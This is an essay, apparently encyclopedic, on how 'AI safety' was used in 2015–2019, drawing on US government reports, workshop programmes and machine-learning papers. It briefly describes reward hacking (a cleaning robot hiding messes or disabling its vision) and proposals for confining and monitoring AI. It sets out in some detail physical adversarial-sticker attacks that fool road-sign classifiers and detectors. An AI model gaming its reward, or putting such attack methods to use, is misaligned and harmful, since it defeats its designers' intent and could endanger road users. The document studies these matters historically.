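# Self-driving cars as the default meaning of "AI safety", 2015–2019

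## Government and expert reports, 2016–2020

Between 2015 and 2019, people used the term "AI safety" in at least two ways. Some meant preventing physical harm from machines that use artificial intelligence (AI), such as self-driving cars. Others meant making AI systems, above all very capable ones, pursue what people intend. One hypothesis is that the self-driving car was the default meaning, the one a speaker could expect an audience to supply when nobody explained the term. Official reports from those years offer one way to test it.

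In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science staff, announced a series of public workshops on artificial intelligence and a working group of federal agencies. That October the inquiry produced a policy report and a plan for federally funded research, both of which discuss safety at some length. Officials wrote them for readers outside the field, so they repeatedly had to choose examples those readers would recognise. Four features of such texts help show what "AI safety" meant by default: which example the writers gave first, which sense of the term they used without a qualifier, how often the words appear, and what action the writers recommended.

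### The Pittsburgh workshop

OSTP co-hosted five workshops between late May and early July 2016, including one devoted entirely to safety, held on 28 June at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. On the page announcing it, Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the organisers wrote that many technical leaders now thought doubts about safety were the main limit on the use of AI, and that some experts rated the ability to assure safety above any improvement in the algorithms. Their example was "an autonomous vehicle driving through a highway construction zone on a rainy night". Spice (2016), in the university's press release, *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, reused the scene and made it harder by requiring the car to get a human driver's attention and hand over control. Spice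 called the example "soon-to-be-familiar", which seems about right for June 2016, when readers could easily picture a self-driving car but hardly any had sat in one.

So people who could choose any example when addressing the public chose a car. The programme was broader than the advertisement. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists the speakers over two days, first at a technical meeting on 27 June, which the university ran separately, and then at the public event with OSTP.

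Nine people spoke on the first day. William Scherlis, the organiser, Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft introduced the subject. (Microsoft lists a talk called *Reflections on Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, presumably Horvitz's, since he was the only person from the company on that day's programme.) Horvitz discussed failures that a system's designers had not thought to model, and said scientists would have to engage with worries about superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, warned that a single accident could turn the public against the whole field. His ethical puzzles were about driving, including how many deer a self-driving car should count as equal to one human driver.

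Two of that day's speakers used "AI safety" in a sense closer to alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, talked about the harm that could result if designers specify a system's values slightly wrong. Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, presented *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he and five co-authors had released that month. He treated the long-term worries as extreme versions of ordinary accidents and thought the best way to approach them was through the systems of the day. The other talks were by Tom Mitchell and Claire Le Goues of Carnegie Mellon and Robert Rahmer of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Le Goues compared AI failures to software bugs.

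Seventeen presenters followed on 28 June, in four sessions:

- **Applications and safety requirements:** Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, John Launchbury of the defence research agency DARPA, Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA, and Andy Grotto of the National Security Council.
- **Algorithms and intrinsic safety:** Claire Tomlin, Tom Dietterich, Emma Brunskill and Michael Littman, all from universities.
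- **Mathematical models and reasoning:** Jeannette Wing of Microsoft, Kathleen Fisher of Tufts, Anupam Datta of Carnegie Mellon and Sarah Loos of Google.
- **Systems and safety engineering:** Mike Wagner of Carnegie Mellon, Drew Bagnell of Uber, Reid Simmons of the National Science Foundation, Brian Murray of the car-parts maker ZF and Doug Schmidt of Vanderbilt.

Three of the seventeen, Bagnell, Murray and Loos, worked for companies with a direct stake in vehicles, counting Google, which was developing a self-driving car. Cars and health care came up often over the two days, but most of the talks were about verification, or how to show that a learning system will behave properly where failure does serious harm. Few of those present seem to have considered controlling superhuman machines a serious problem. Mallah and Amodei were on the programme only for the 27th, so anyone who attended only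 the public event would have missed them.

That is the engineering sense of AI safety, which means using the methods of safety engineering to prevent physical harm, and the self-driving car was used to promote it. It is less clear whether people at the workshop chiefly meant self-driving cars when they talked about AI safety. Grotto's talk suggests another reason for the choice of examples. Grotto compared AI with genetically modified crops, which European consumers had rejected despite their benefits, and several speakers shared the fear of a similar backlash. A self-driving car crash is the obvious accident for someone with that fear to worry about, because it would be public and fatal and would probably happen soon.

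### Cars and drones as the model regulatory problem

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* is a policy report by the National Science and Technology Council, dated 12 October 2016. The Council coordinates science policy across the federal agencies, and Felten co-chaired the subcommittee that drafted the report. The report covers vehicles most fully in its chapter on regulation, in a five-page case study that also covers drones.

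The Council started from the general rule that when AI enters a product that is already regulated, officials should weigh the risks AI may remove against those it may add. They should first ask whether existing rules already cover the new risk, and they should look for ways to keep compliance costs from slowing useful inventions. OSTP's request for comments had drawn 161 responses, and the respondents mostly agreed that broad regulation of AI was inadvisable for the time being and that existing rules should adapt. The Council gave motor vehicle regulation as an example of such adaptation.

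Cars fit this rule unusually well. A car comes with a regulator (the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration), a body of federal standards, a power of recall and a measured death rate, roughly one fatality for every 100 million vehicle miles. The Council took that rate as the bar and called matching it "a formidable challenge". Its explanation runs as follows:

1. Nobody can write down the task of driving concisely. It includes steering, noticing obstacles and coping with a flat tyre, and a system that does each part well may still combine or rank them badly.
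2. Obeying every traffic law is not enough. A skilled driver will cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash or to pass a double-parked vehicle.
3. Such situations are rare, but human drivers fail rarely too. A system that is to fail no more often than they do must therefore handle a great many rare situations correctly.
4. Engineers can trust a system that learns from data more in situations that resemble its training data. Somebody must therefore assemble data with enough of the rare and dangerous cases in it.
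5. Commercial airlines share reports of incidents, including minor ones. The car industry had no comparable system in 2016. It reported only fatal accidents consistently, and without records of near misses a developer needs many more miles of testing to establish that a system is safe.

The last point led to a recommendation that the Department of Transportation work with industry and researchers to share more data. The argument would hold for any learning system that operates outside a controlled environment, not only cars, which is presumably why the Council gave the case five pages.

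The aircraft half of the case study has less to do with AI than the title suggests, because the Federal Aviation Administration's drone rules regulated a person at the controls. The main new rule, in force from 29 August 2016, allowed commercial daytime flights of drones under 55 pounds, at 400 feet or lower and within sight of the licensed operator controlling them. The agency had announced no clear path for fully autonomous flight.

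The most important step for cars was the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, which the administration had released on 20 September 2016. Its first part gave guidance to manufacturers, developers and other organisations, with a 15-point "Safety Assessment" covering how a company designs, develops, tests and deploys a highly automated vehicle. The second part offered states a model policy that separated federal and state responsibilities, so that manufacturers would not face fifty different regimes but states could still experiment. The third described the highway safety agency's existing powers to interpret rules flexibly, grant limited exemptions for testing unusual designs, and get unsafe vehicles off the road. The fourth discussed powers the agency might seek later. The Department of Transportation planned to revise the guidance and the model state policy regularly as data came in.

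The policy called for something like a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Elsewhere in the report, the Council listed the safety case among the things AI developers should learn from older branches of engineering. This suggests that government had come closest to making companies think through AI safety point by point in the case of cars. No other use of AI in the report receives such specific safety guidance, except perhaps weapons, for which a 2012 Defense Department directive required rigorous testing and senior review before development and again before fielding.

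The Council's list of AI policy areas that the State Department expected to watch abroad included privacy, long-term employment and the "safety of autonomous vehicles". The list mentioned safety only in connection with vehicles. The Council also used the self-driving car as its example when it defined autonomy. It then added that autonomy was a much broader concept "despite the focus in much of the literature on cars and aircraft", and mentioned automated financial trading and the selection of online content. This clarification suggests that the Council expected readers to associate autonomy mainly with vehicles.

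### A chapter on safety without self-driving cars

However, the National Science and Technology Council's three-page chapter on safety, "Safety and Control", does not mention self-driving cars. It mentions ordinary vehicles once, at the end of a list of systems from which AI developers could learn, after aircraft, power plants and bridges.

The running example is a cleaning robot, which the Council took from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and quoted at length. The paper's five problems ask how to stop the robot from

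- knocking over a vase because that makes the cleaning faster (negative side effects);
- covering a mess, or switching off its own vision, because its designers reward it when it sees no mess (reward hacking);
- throwing away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers when nobody has time to check every decision (scalable oversight);
- trying out a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration);
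- applying habits from a factory floor in an office, where they may be dangerous (distributional shift).

The last of these is close to the problem of rare cases on the road. In the second, a robot that hides the mess earns its reward but defeats the reward's purpose, and nothing in the Council's account of driving corresponds to that. By borrowing the paper's list, officials brought much of the alignment sense of "AI safety" into a chapter about safety engineering, apparently without seeing any need to note the change in meaning. They explained that a machine's intelligence can be "deep but narrow" and that the challenge is to give it common sense.

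In the executive summary, the Council wrote that safety concerns arise when AI controls "physical-world equipment", and that the main difficulty is moving from the closed world of the laboratory to the open world, where unexpected things happen. It placed concerns about decisions that affect people's lives, such as bail or hiring, under fairness. But it considered the two problems technically related, because in both of them developers try to avoid unintended behaviour and to gather evidence that it is unlikely. The fairness discussion includes Moore's point from Pittsburgh that the best available safeguard was to list the bad outcomes and test for each, as well as the example of a photo-captioning system that had labelled pictures of dark-skinned people as gorillas.

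By hand count, "AI safety" occurs nine times in the whole text, including notes and references. Vehicle terms occur 26 times: "automated vehicle" in the singular or plural 18 times, "autonomous vehicle" five times and "self-driving" three times. Despite the higher total for vehicle terms, their distribution does not suggest that "AI safety" mainly meant the safety of self-driving cars. Sixteen of the 26 are in the case study on pages 18 to 22, where "AI safety" never occurs, and none is in the chapter on safety and control. The people who regulated automated cars wrote of "vehicle safety", "road safety" or just "safety".

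The nine uses of "AI safety" also fall into two groups. Five are titles, with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appearing three times and the Future of Life Institute's "AI Safety Conference in Puerto Rico" twice. The other four are in the Council's own voice and carry the engineering sense, one in the sentence about leaving the laboratory and three in the phrase "AI safety engineering". By 2016, people concerned with alignment were already putting the term in the names of their papers and meetings, while officials who used it unprompted meant something closer to conventional safety engineering. Nine uses is a small sample, and a different drafter could have changed the count, but the pattern is consistent with the Pittsburgh programme.

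The Council also wanted "AI safety engineering" to become a mature field. It argued that fields of engineering begin as a craft practised intuitively by gifted amateurs, pass through a commercial stage of skilled practitioners and rules of thumb, and mature when they have established theory, rigorous methods and trained professionals. Machine learning, in its view, was still "as much art as science". Recommendation 19 therefore asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to work together to develop the field, but did not assign funding or a responsible agency. It concerned AI in general, while separate recommendations on vehicles were addressed to the Department of Transportation.

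### Long-term concerns and the public comments

The Council discussed superintelligence in a few paragraphs near the front of its report. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. It described the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, and mentioned both the fear that people would lose control of their future and a more optimistic view in which the machines serve as assistants and teammates.

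The Council concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. On this reasoning, the government could decide what to do about self-driving cars without first settling how likely superintelligence was. The Council said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on the less extreme ones already visible, in security, privacy and safety, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

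The argument depends on the claim that the two sets of policies coincide, which some of the comments sent to OSTP had given reasons to doubt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep highly capable AI under control, reprinted a selection of the comments in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). In one of them, MIRI researcher Andrew Critch argued that machine learning advanced by building something and seeing what happened, and that nobody could safely approach superintelligent machines this way. He said researchers should begin on a theory that would let them reason about such a machine before switching it on. Testing cars on the road would not yield such a theory. Nick Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, listed four topics ready for funding: oversight when feedback is sparse, systems that do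 not resist interruption, reward hacking, and learning what people value. Two of the four match problems in Amodei's paper. This supports the Council's view that near-term and long-term work overlap, though interruption is not among the paper's five problems.

MIRI nevertheless called the outcome "very promising", because the White House had acknowledged the discussion and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI was devoted to the alignment sense of "AI safety", and its welcome for a few paragraphs and a research recommendation suggests that it did not think this sense was already dominant in Washington.

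The comments that MIRI reprinted also give some reason to doubt that ordinary people heard "AI safety" and thought of cars. MIRI chose them because they touched on safety and long-term outcomes, so they can't show how common any view was among all 161 responses. Sven Koenig, writing for the Association for Computing Machinery's artificial intelligence group, said that media coverage and celebrity opinion had led parts of the public to fear superhuman machines. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society in the field, said much the same and reported that most AI researchers were sceptical of Bostrom's superintelligence. The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI as a misunderstanding of the technology. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and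 school debating clubs, and then mentioned driverless cars as an area where researchers were already thinking carefully about how machines make decisions.

These comments suggest that in 2016 the picture of AI danger most familiar to the public may have been the runaway machine. Experts who brought up cars, hospitals, or trading systems were to some extent trying to replace that picture. The car would then be the default meaning of AI safety only among people who wanted a sober conversation, not among the public at large. Barack Obama made a similar distinction in an interview with *Wired* that autumn. He said that general AI was still a reasonably long way off and that the national security team should worry more about near-term threats, though he granted that it was prudent to watch for signs of general intelligence.

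AAAI's comment states the engineering view most clearly and may be the origin of Recommendation 19. The society, whose president, Dietterich, had spoken in Pittsburgh, asked for "a discipline of AI Safety Engineering" to be created and funded, which would learn from safety practice in other fields. It argued that losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous or semi-autonomous system. If so, "AI safety" needs no separate alignment sense, because a misdirected superintelligence is another control failure. Critch objects that a very capable system, unlike ordinary machinery, would find ways around its constraints that look creative, as an intelligent adversary would. Much of the later argument over the term is about this disagreement.

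In the passage that MIRI reprinted from X's comment, Alex Kozak endorsed the five problems in Amodei's paper as the right technical challenges for developers, and illustrated reward hacking with cleaning robots that cover up messes. The comment is slightly surprising because X, the Google laboratory where the company's self-driving car began, had as much reason as any respondent to treat safety and cars as one subject. Boeing's respondent, Manuel Beltran, wrote about brain emulation and the ethics of artificial general intelligence in the reprinted passage, and did not mention aircraft.

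### The companion research plan

According to slides from the HPC User Forum, the subcommittee on machine learning drafted the policy report between May and September, and a separate task force drafted the research plan, the second document of October 2016, between June and September. Two of the Pittsburgh speakers were on the task force, Matheny as co-chair and Launchbury as a member. The Computing Community Consortium (2016), an organisation of computing researchers, remarked within days that the plan had received less press than the policy report.

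The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) sets out seven strategies, the fourth of which is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. It gives four reasons why this is difficult: environments too complex to test exhaustively, behaviour that emerges as a system keeps learning after release, goals that programmers fail to translate correctly into instructions, and the variety of human responses. The third, which the plan calls "goal misspecification", is the central worry of alignment researchers, but for all four the Council cited a presentation on a Defense Department roadmap for autonomy.

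The Council called for research into systems that can explain their results, because a doctor, for example, has to justify a diagnosis, and that deserve their users' trust. Engineers also need better ways to verify that a system meets its specification and to validate that it meets its users' needs. A system that runs for long periods may have to detect, diagnose and repair its own faults. Designers must protect systems from attackers who contaminate training data or alter an object slightly so that a machine fails to recognise it.

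After these comes a heading that has no counterpart in the policy report: "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". Under it the Council considered software that rewrites itself substantially without human programmers, and called for four kinds of research:

- architectures that monitor themselves and check that behaviour still matches the designers' original goals;
- methods of confinement, so that nobody releases a system by accident while testing it;
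- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want;
- frameworks of values that provably survive self-modification.

This is nearly the strongest form of the alignment sense, and it appears in a federal document from the same month in which the Council advised against letting such concerns drive policy. The two texts are compatible. The policy report had also recommended research on longer-term capabilities, and a paragraph of research topics commits nobody to a law or a budget. The plan set objectives and left specific research agendas to the agencies. The difference mainly shows that the meaning of "AI safety" depended on who was writing and for whom. A task force of research managers, writing for other research managers, could list self-modifying software beside explainable diagnosis without expecting objections.

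| Phrase | Policy report, whole text | Research plan, pages 1–31 |
|---|---|---|
| "AI safety" | 9 | 4 |
| "automated vehicle(s)" | 18 | 0 |
| "autonomous vehicle(s)" | 5 | 0 |
| "self-driving" | 3 | 0 |

The count for the plan was also done by hand, includes notes, and stops just past the end of the safety strategy on page 30. In those pages, "AI safety" appears four times. Two of these uses are preceded by "long-term", and a third is in the title of Amodei's paper, cited in a footnote. The fourth is the only unqualified use in the Council's own words. It appears in a sentence that calls for investment "to advance AI safety and security" and lists long-term safety as one part of that work. If these readers had taken "AI safety" to mean alignment by default, "long-term" would have been unnecessary. The qualifier therefore implies that the plain term suggested present systems, though not necessarily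 cars.

In the footnote to that sentence, however, the Council supported its call for investment in AI safety and security by citing Amodei's paper, a set of research priorities by Stuart Russell and others associated with the Future of Life Institute, an article by Dietterich and Horvitz on the rise of concerns about AI, and a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence. None of these is a work of automotive engineering. Officials who looked for literature under the name "AI safety" found these works and cited them for their general claim as well as for the long-term part.

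The plan mentions transport mainly among AI's benefits. The Council expected AI to make every kind of travel safer and to make drivers more aware of their surroundings. The success featured in the safety strategy is a NASA program for detecting anomalies. When NASA and its partners tested it on a military transport plane, it predicted valve failures and saved ten times its $70,000 cost by reducing maintenance and delays. The strategy refers to driving only once, where the Council cites "manual controls for vehicles" as a model of a complex system that people trust because they can see how it works and take back control.

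The plan's omission of self-driving cars is weak evidence of what its drafters pictured when they heard "AI safety". The task force was told to concentrate on areas that industry was unlikely to fund, and carmakers and technology companies were already spending heavily on automated driving. A drafter who thought of cars whenever anyone mentioned AI safety would still have had good reason to leave them out. The plan does show that alignment already had a recognised place in federal research policy.

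### The 2019 update

Three years later a different administration revised the plan. In September 2018, officials asked for comments on the 2016 text and received nearly 50 responses, none of which called for removing any strategy. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) therefore keeps all seven strategies and adds an eighth, on partnerships between government, universities, industry and allies.

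The safety strategy keeps its old headings, including the one on long-term safety and value alignment, and adds an opening section called "Creating robust and trustworthy AI systems". The Council also rewrote the strategy's one-line summary. In 2016 it wanted assurance that systems would operate safely and securely, "in a controlled, well-defined, and well-understood manner", wording that would also suit industrial machinery. In 2019 it wanted to know how to design systems that are "reliable, dependable, safe, and trustworthy", which lists safety as one of several good qualities.

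The new emphasis reflected the comments, in which respondents had asked for trustworthy systems and described them in terms of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Many also wanted more investment in particular applications. The Council listed these as manufacturing, health care, medical imaging, weather, cybersecurity, education, physics and, last, transportation. The order may mean nothing. But in 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the kind of accident Moore had warned of in Pittsburgh. If researchers and professional societies had then thought of AI safety mainly in terms of cars, one would expect cars to stand out among the concerns that officials reported, but they do not stand out in the themes the Council drew from the comments. "Trustworthy" had begun to be the term for concerns that fell between self-driving cars and superintelligence,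 and it applied to lending decisions and medical scans as readily as to either.

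## Machine-learning papers and workshops

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is the strongest counterexample to the idea that "AI safety" meant self-driving cars. The officials who drafted the 2016 federal reports relied on it. Amodei and his co-authors wrote the paper for machine-learning researchers and needed an ordinary machine whose mistakes anyone could picture. They chose a cleaning robot, though a self-driving car would also have worked.

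Putting a car in the robot's place gives a possible reason, because only some of the five problems survive the change:

- **Distributional shift** survives easily, since a car trained on dry roads will sooner or later meet snow.
- **Safe exploration** does too, because a car can't find out what a collision is like by having one.
- **Scalable oversight** carries over in part, as nobody can grade every second of a drive.
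- **Negative side effects** are familiar on the road, but traffic law already forbids many of the worst ones, whereas no law tells a robot to go round the vase.
- **Reward hacking** fits worst, because passengers notice when a car has taken them to the wrong address.

The robot was a useful example for writers interested in machines with incomplete or badly chosen goals. Driving has a comparatively clear goal, even if nobody can write down the whole task, and most of the difficulty is in achieving it under all conditions.

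In 2017 Rowan McAllister and colleagues published *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, adapting the title of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by replacing "AI" with "Autonomous Vehicle". They would have had little need to change the term if their readers had thought the two meant the same thing. A single title is thin evidence, but the same distinction appears repeatedly in research from these years.

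### Uncertainty and a fatal crash

Engineers usually build self-driving software as a chain of stages. Perception identifies what is around the car, prediction estimates what other road users will do next, and planning chooses a manoeuvre. If each stage passes on only its best guess, later stages process a doubtful guess as if it were certain. McAllister and colleagues proposed that every stage should also pass on its uncertainty, so that the planner can slow the car when the perception results are uncertain.

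For this to work, a neural network has to produce a usable measure of its own uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017) set out a method in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* They opened with two failures. In May 2016, a person using an assisted-driving system died after it confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. In the other case, which the National Science and Technology Council had discussed under fairness, an image classifier labelled two Black people as gorillas. Kendall and Gal argued that both systems would probably have avoided disaster if they had been able to assign high uncertainty to these outputs.

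They distinguished two sorts of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the observation itself, such as a blurred edge or a distant object, and more training data will not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance, and more data of the right kind will. To capture the aleatoric sort in a task such as estimating the distance of every pixel, they had the network output both an estimate $\hat{y}_i$ for pixel $i$ and a variance $\hat{\sigma}_i^2$, and trained it to minimise the average over all pixels of

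$$\frac{1}{2\hat{\sigma}_i^2}\lVert y_i-\hat{y}_i\rVert^2+\frac{1}{2}\log\hat{\sigma}_i^2$$

where $y_i$ is the true distance. A large variance shrinks the first term, so the network can in effect excuse an error by declaring itself unsure. The second term charges it for doing so, which stops it from being unsure about everything. Nobody has to label the training images with the correct degree of doubt.

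The method estimates epistemic uncertainty by running the same image through the network many times, switching off a random selection of its units on each run. If the answers vary widely, the network has probably seen too few similar images. The total uncertainty is roughly the spread of these answers plus the average of the variances the network predicts on each run.

This raised performance on standard benchmarks by 1 to 3 per cent over networks without it. Kendall and Gal also found that with large datasets, modelling aleatoric uncertainty helps most, since the data already removes much of the uncertainty caused by limited training examples. But aleatoric uncertainty alone can't identify an input unlike anything in the training data, and an unfamiliar trailer across the road may be such an input. The kind of uncertainty that most improves benchmark results may therefore not be the kind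 that would have helped in the crash. Kendall and Gal did not recreate the crash, and their claim about it remains a plausible guess. They used it to explain why uncertainty matters, but their experiments were on labelling and measuring images.

### The stop sign

Research on adversarial examples relied on cars even more. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model err. The early work had no connection with vehicles. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had shown that changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to see could make a good classifier mislabel an image it had previously labelled correctly. Such an error does little damage when the image is just a photograph, but a car that misreads a stop sign might kill someone.

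Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) made that connection and then questioned it in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They pointed out that a camera in a moving car sees a sign from many distances and angles, whereas earlier experimenters had photographed their printed images at close range. They photographed stop signs from a car window and altered 100 of the pictures by three existing methods to fool YOLO, a widely used object detector. They then printed the signs on office paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to seeing a full-sized sign from a few metres.

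At the shorter distance, the detector found 65 per cent of the unaltered signs and 29 per cent of those altered by the method that worked best at that distance. At the longer distance, it found 28 per cent of the unaltered signs and 27 per cent of those altered by the same method, so the alteration made almost no difference. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car approaching a sign would read it correctly in most frames.

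These numbers don't fully support the paper's title. At the longer distance the detector missed 72 per cent of the unaltered signs, so an attack could do little to make it worse. One attack also worked better from further away. When the researchers used the simplest of the three methods to design alterations that would fool a sign classifier, the detector found 47 per cent of the altered signs close up but only 7 per cent at the longer distance, compared with 30 per cent of the unaltered signs at that distance. They attributed this to a coarser pattern that was more visible from afar. A more accurate conclusion would be that each pattern works best at a particular distance.

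Shortly afterwards, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed a pattern to work over a whole range of distances and angles. Researchers call the ability to cope with unfamiliar or malicious inputs robustness. Eykholt and colleagues gave four reasons for choosing road signs, which go some way to explain why driving became a stock motivation for work on it:

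- Signs are visually simple, so it is hard to hide an alteration on one.
- They stand outdoors, where light, distance and viewing angle keep changing.
- They matter for safety.
- An attacker who can't get into a car's computer can still walk up to a sign.

Only the third reason is about safety itself. The first two make the sign a demanding test, and the fourth makes the attacker believable. Signs were also practical to use because researchers already had public collections of American and German sign photographs to train their classifiers on.

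The method runs as follows:

1. Photograph the sign from various distances and angles, and make more variants by computer, cropping the images and changing their brightness and shape.
2. Search for a pattern that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong answer, with a penalty that concentrates the changes in a few places. This reveals the areas of the sign to which the classifier is most sensitive.
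3. Cover those areas with a mask shaped like graffiti, which passers-by tend to ignore, and search again for a pattern confined to the mask.
4. Print the pattern, cut it out and stick it on a real sign.

In the search, the researchers looked for the pattern $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

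The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the pattern small inside the mask $M_x$. The second, a "non-printability score", penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term measures how far the classifier $f_\theta$ is from giving the attacker's chosen label $y^*$, averaged over all the views $x_i$ of the sign. The transformation $T_i$ turns and scales the pattern to match each view. The averaging addresses the problem of distance, because a pattern that works from only one spot scores badly.

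Eykholt and colleagues attacked two classifiers that they had trained themselves, LISA-CNN on American road signs and GTSRB-CNN on German ones. They replaced the stop signs in the German data with photographs of American ones. They counted an attack as a success only if the model classified the stop sign as the speed limit they had chosen.

| Classifier and alteration | Standing camera | Moving car |
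|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN, poster over the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN, stickers resembling graffiti | 66.7% | not reported |
| LISA-CNN, black and white abstract stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB-CNN, abstract stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

Each result for the stationary camera is based on 15 photographs taken from 5 to 40 feet away. For the moving tests, the researchers fixed a smartphone to a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign, drove towards it at up to 20 miles an hour and classified every tenth frame.

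These rates are high, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the classifiers' internals and cropped every image to the sign by hand before classification. When they used a looser, partly random crop, LISA-CNN gave the chosen wrong answer 70 per cent of the time and GTSRB-CNN 60 per cent, although they were still wrong 90 and 100 per cent of the time, respectively. They also used a sticker to make a general image classifier mistake a microwave oven for a telephone 90 per cent of the time. The method therefore works on more than traffic signs, but they mentioned only the signs in the abstract.

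The cropping became the main point of dispute. In October, Lu's group replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). A classifier names the sign in a picture that is mostly sign, whereas a detector must first find the sign in a street scene, and a car can use a sign classifier only as part of a detector. Lu's group ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster RCNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' own photographs and videos, which Eykholt's group supplied at full resolution. Both detectors found the doctored signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues considered the effect so plain that significance tests would have been pointless.

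Lu and colleagues suggested several reasons why the pattern fooled the classifiers but not detectors. A tight crop, resized to a standard shape, removes most of the differences in distance and angle that the pattern was supposed to survive. The two classifiers took images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had few pixels to change. Detectors also place their boxes inaccurately, which shifts the pattern within the box, and they can use the surroundings. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a detector being fooled this way, and did not think detectors were immune.

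In December, however, both groups produced signs that fooled detectors. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) simulated a wider range of conditions, including different positions of the sign within the scene. In their video, YOLO recognised the sign only when the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake. The stickers also fooled Faster RCNN in many frames, though they had not been designed for it. The note is short and gives no success rates.

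In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), Lu's group computed three patterns from videos of approaches to stop signs. All three reliably fooled Faster RCNN when the researchers inserted them digitally into other videos. On real signs, two of them worked only occasionally. The third and most garish did better, though the researchers wondered whether a tree behind the sign had helped. By the end of 2017, the two groups roughly agreed that an attacker could fool a detector in a moving car. They also had reason to think that this took a conspicuous alteration, unlike the invisible changes that had made adversarial examples famous.

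Other researchers extended the attack to signs that had never been traffic signs. In the drive-by tests in *Rogue Signs* (2018), a car approached printed signs from about 80 feet away at 10 miles an hour. The recognition system combined a simple shape detector with a neural classifier. It gave the attackers' chosen label in about 95 per cent of the frames where it detected an altered traffic sign or a custom-made one, and in 57 per cent of those where it detected an altered logo.

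### Why attack the software at all?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues called the doctored street sign "perhaps the most common motivating scenario" for work on defences against small alterations, and argued that it was a bad example. Their description is the best evidence that driving was the stock example in robustness research.

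Gilmer and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google Brain, examined more than fifty papers and found that nearly all used the same rules. The attacker receives a random image, may change it by no more than a fixed small amount, and wins if the model makes a mistake. These rules hardly match conditions at a road junction. Somebody who wants cars to crash does not need to keep the change small. They can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down (the paper includes a photograph of a stop sign lying flat). These methods require no knowledge of machine learning and work every time.

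Their second objection was about car design. Signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs on them. Designers therefore already need a control system that stays safe when sign recognition fails. They would gain little from a classifier that resisted tiny malicious changes but read ordinary signs less accurately, and many of the proposed defences did reduce ordinary accuracy.

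One can answer that anyone may see a fallen sign and report it, while stickers that look like graffiti could stay up for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accepted a similar point, that an attack that is harder to notice may last longer or be easier to deny. They argued that attackers would prefer subtlety but not require it, and they could find no real system for which an attack required an undetectable change.

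They also noted that papers on defences only occasionally mentioned real-world examples and almost never discussed them at length. Besides the stop sign, they found examples involving malware, face recognition, number plates and forged cheques. The car was the most common example, but most researchers used such examples only briefly, if at all, before returning to benchmarks. These researchers usually classified their work as security. None of the abstracts of the stop-sign papers, on either side of the dispute, contains the phrase "AI safety".

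*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reported the first large-scale measurement of these attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems, and its results partly supported each side. Some published attacks worked 100 per cent of the time against certain functions of certain systems, but they did not transfer well to others, and overall success was much lower than expected from the academic results. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store the locations of signs they have detected. An attacker trying to hide a stop sign must therefore fool the system throughout its approach, since a single correct reading may be enough to store the sign.

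Research on the driving application has also continued after the argument about it ended. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, reviewed a decade of attacks and defences and still described the risk as huge. In their abstract they presented the work as a contribution to "trustworthy AI", the term that had become more prominent in the 2019 federal plan.

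### Workshops at NIPS

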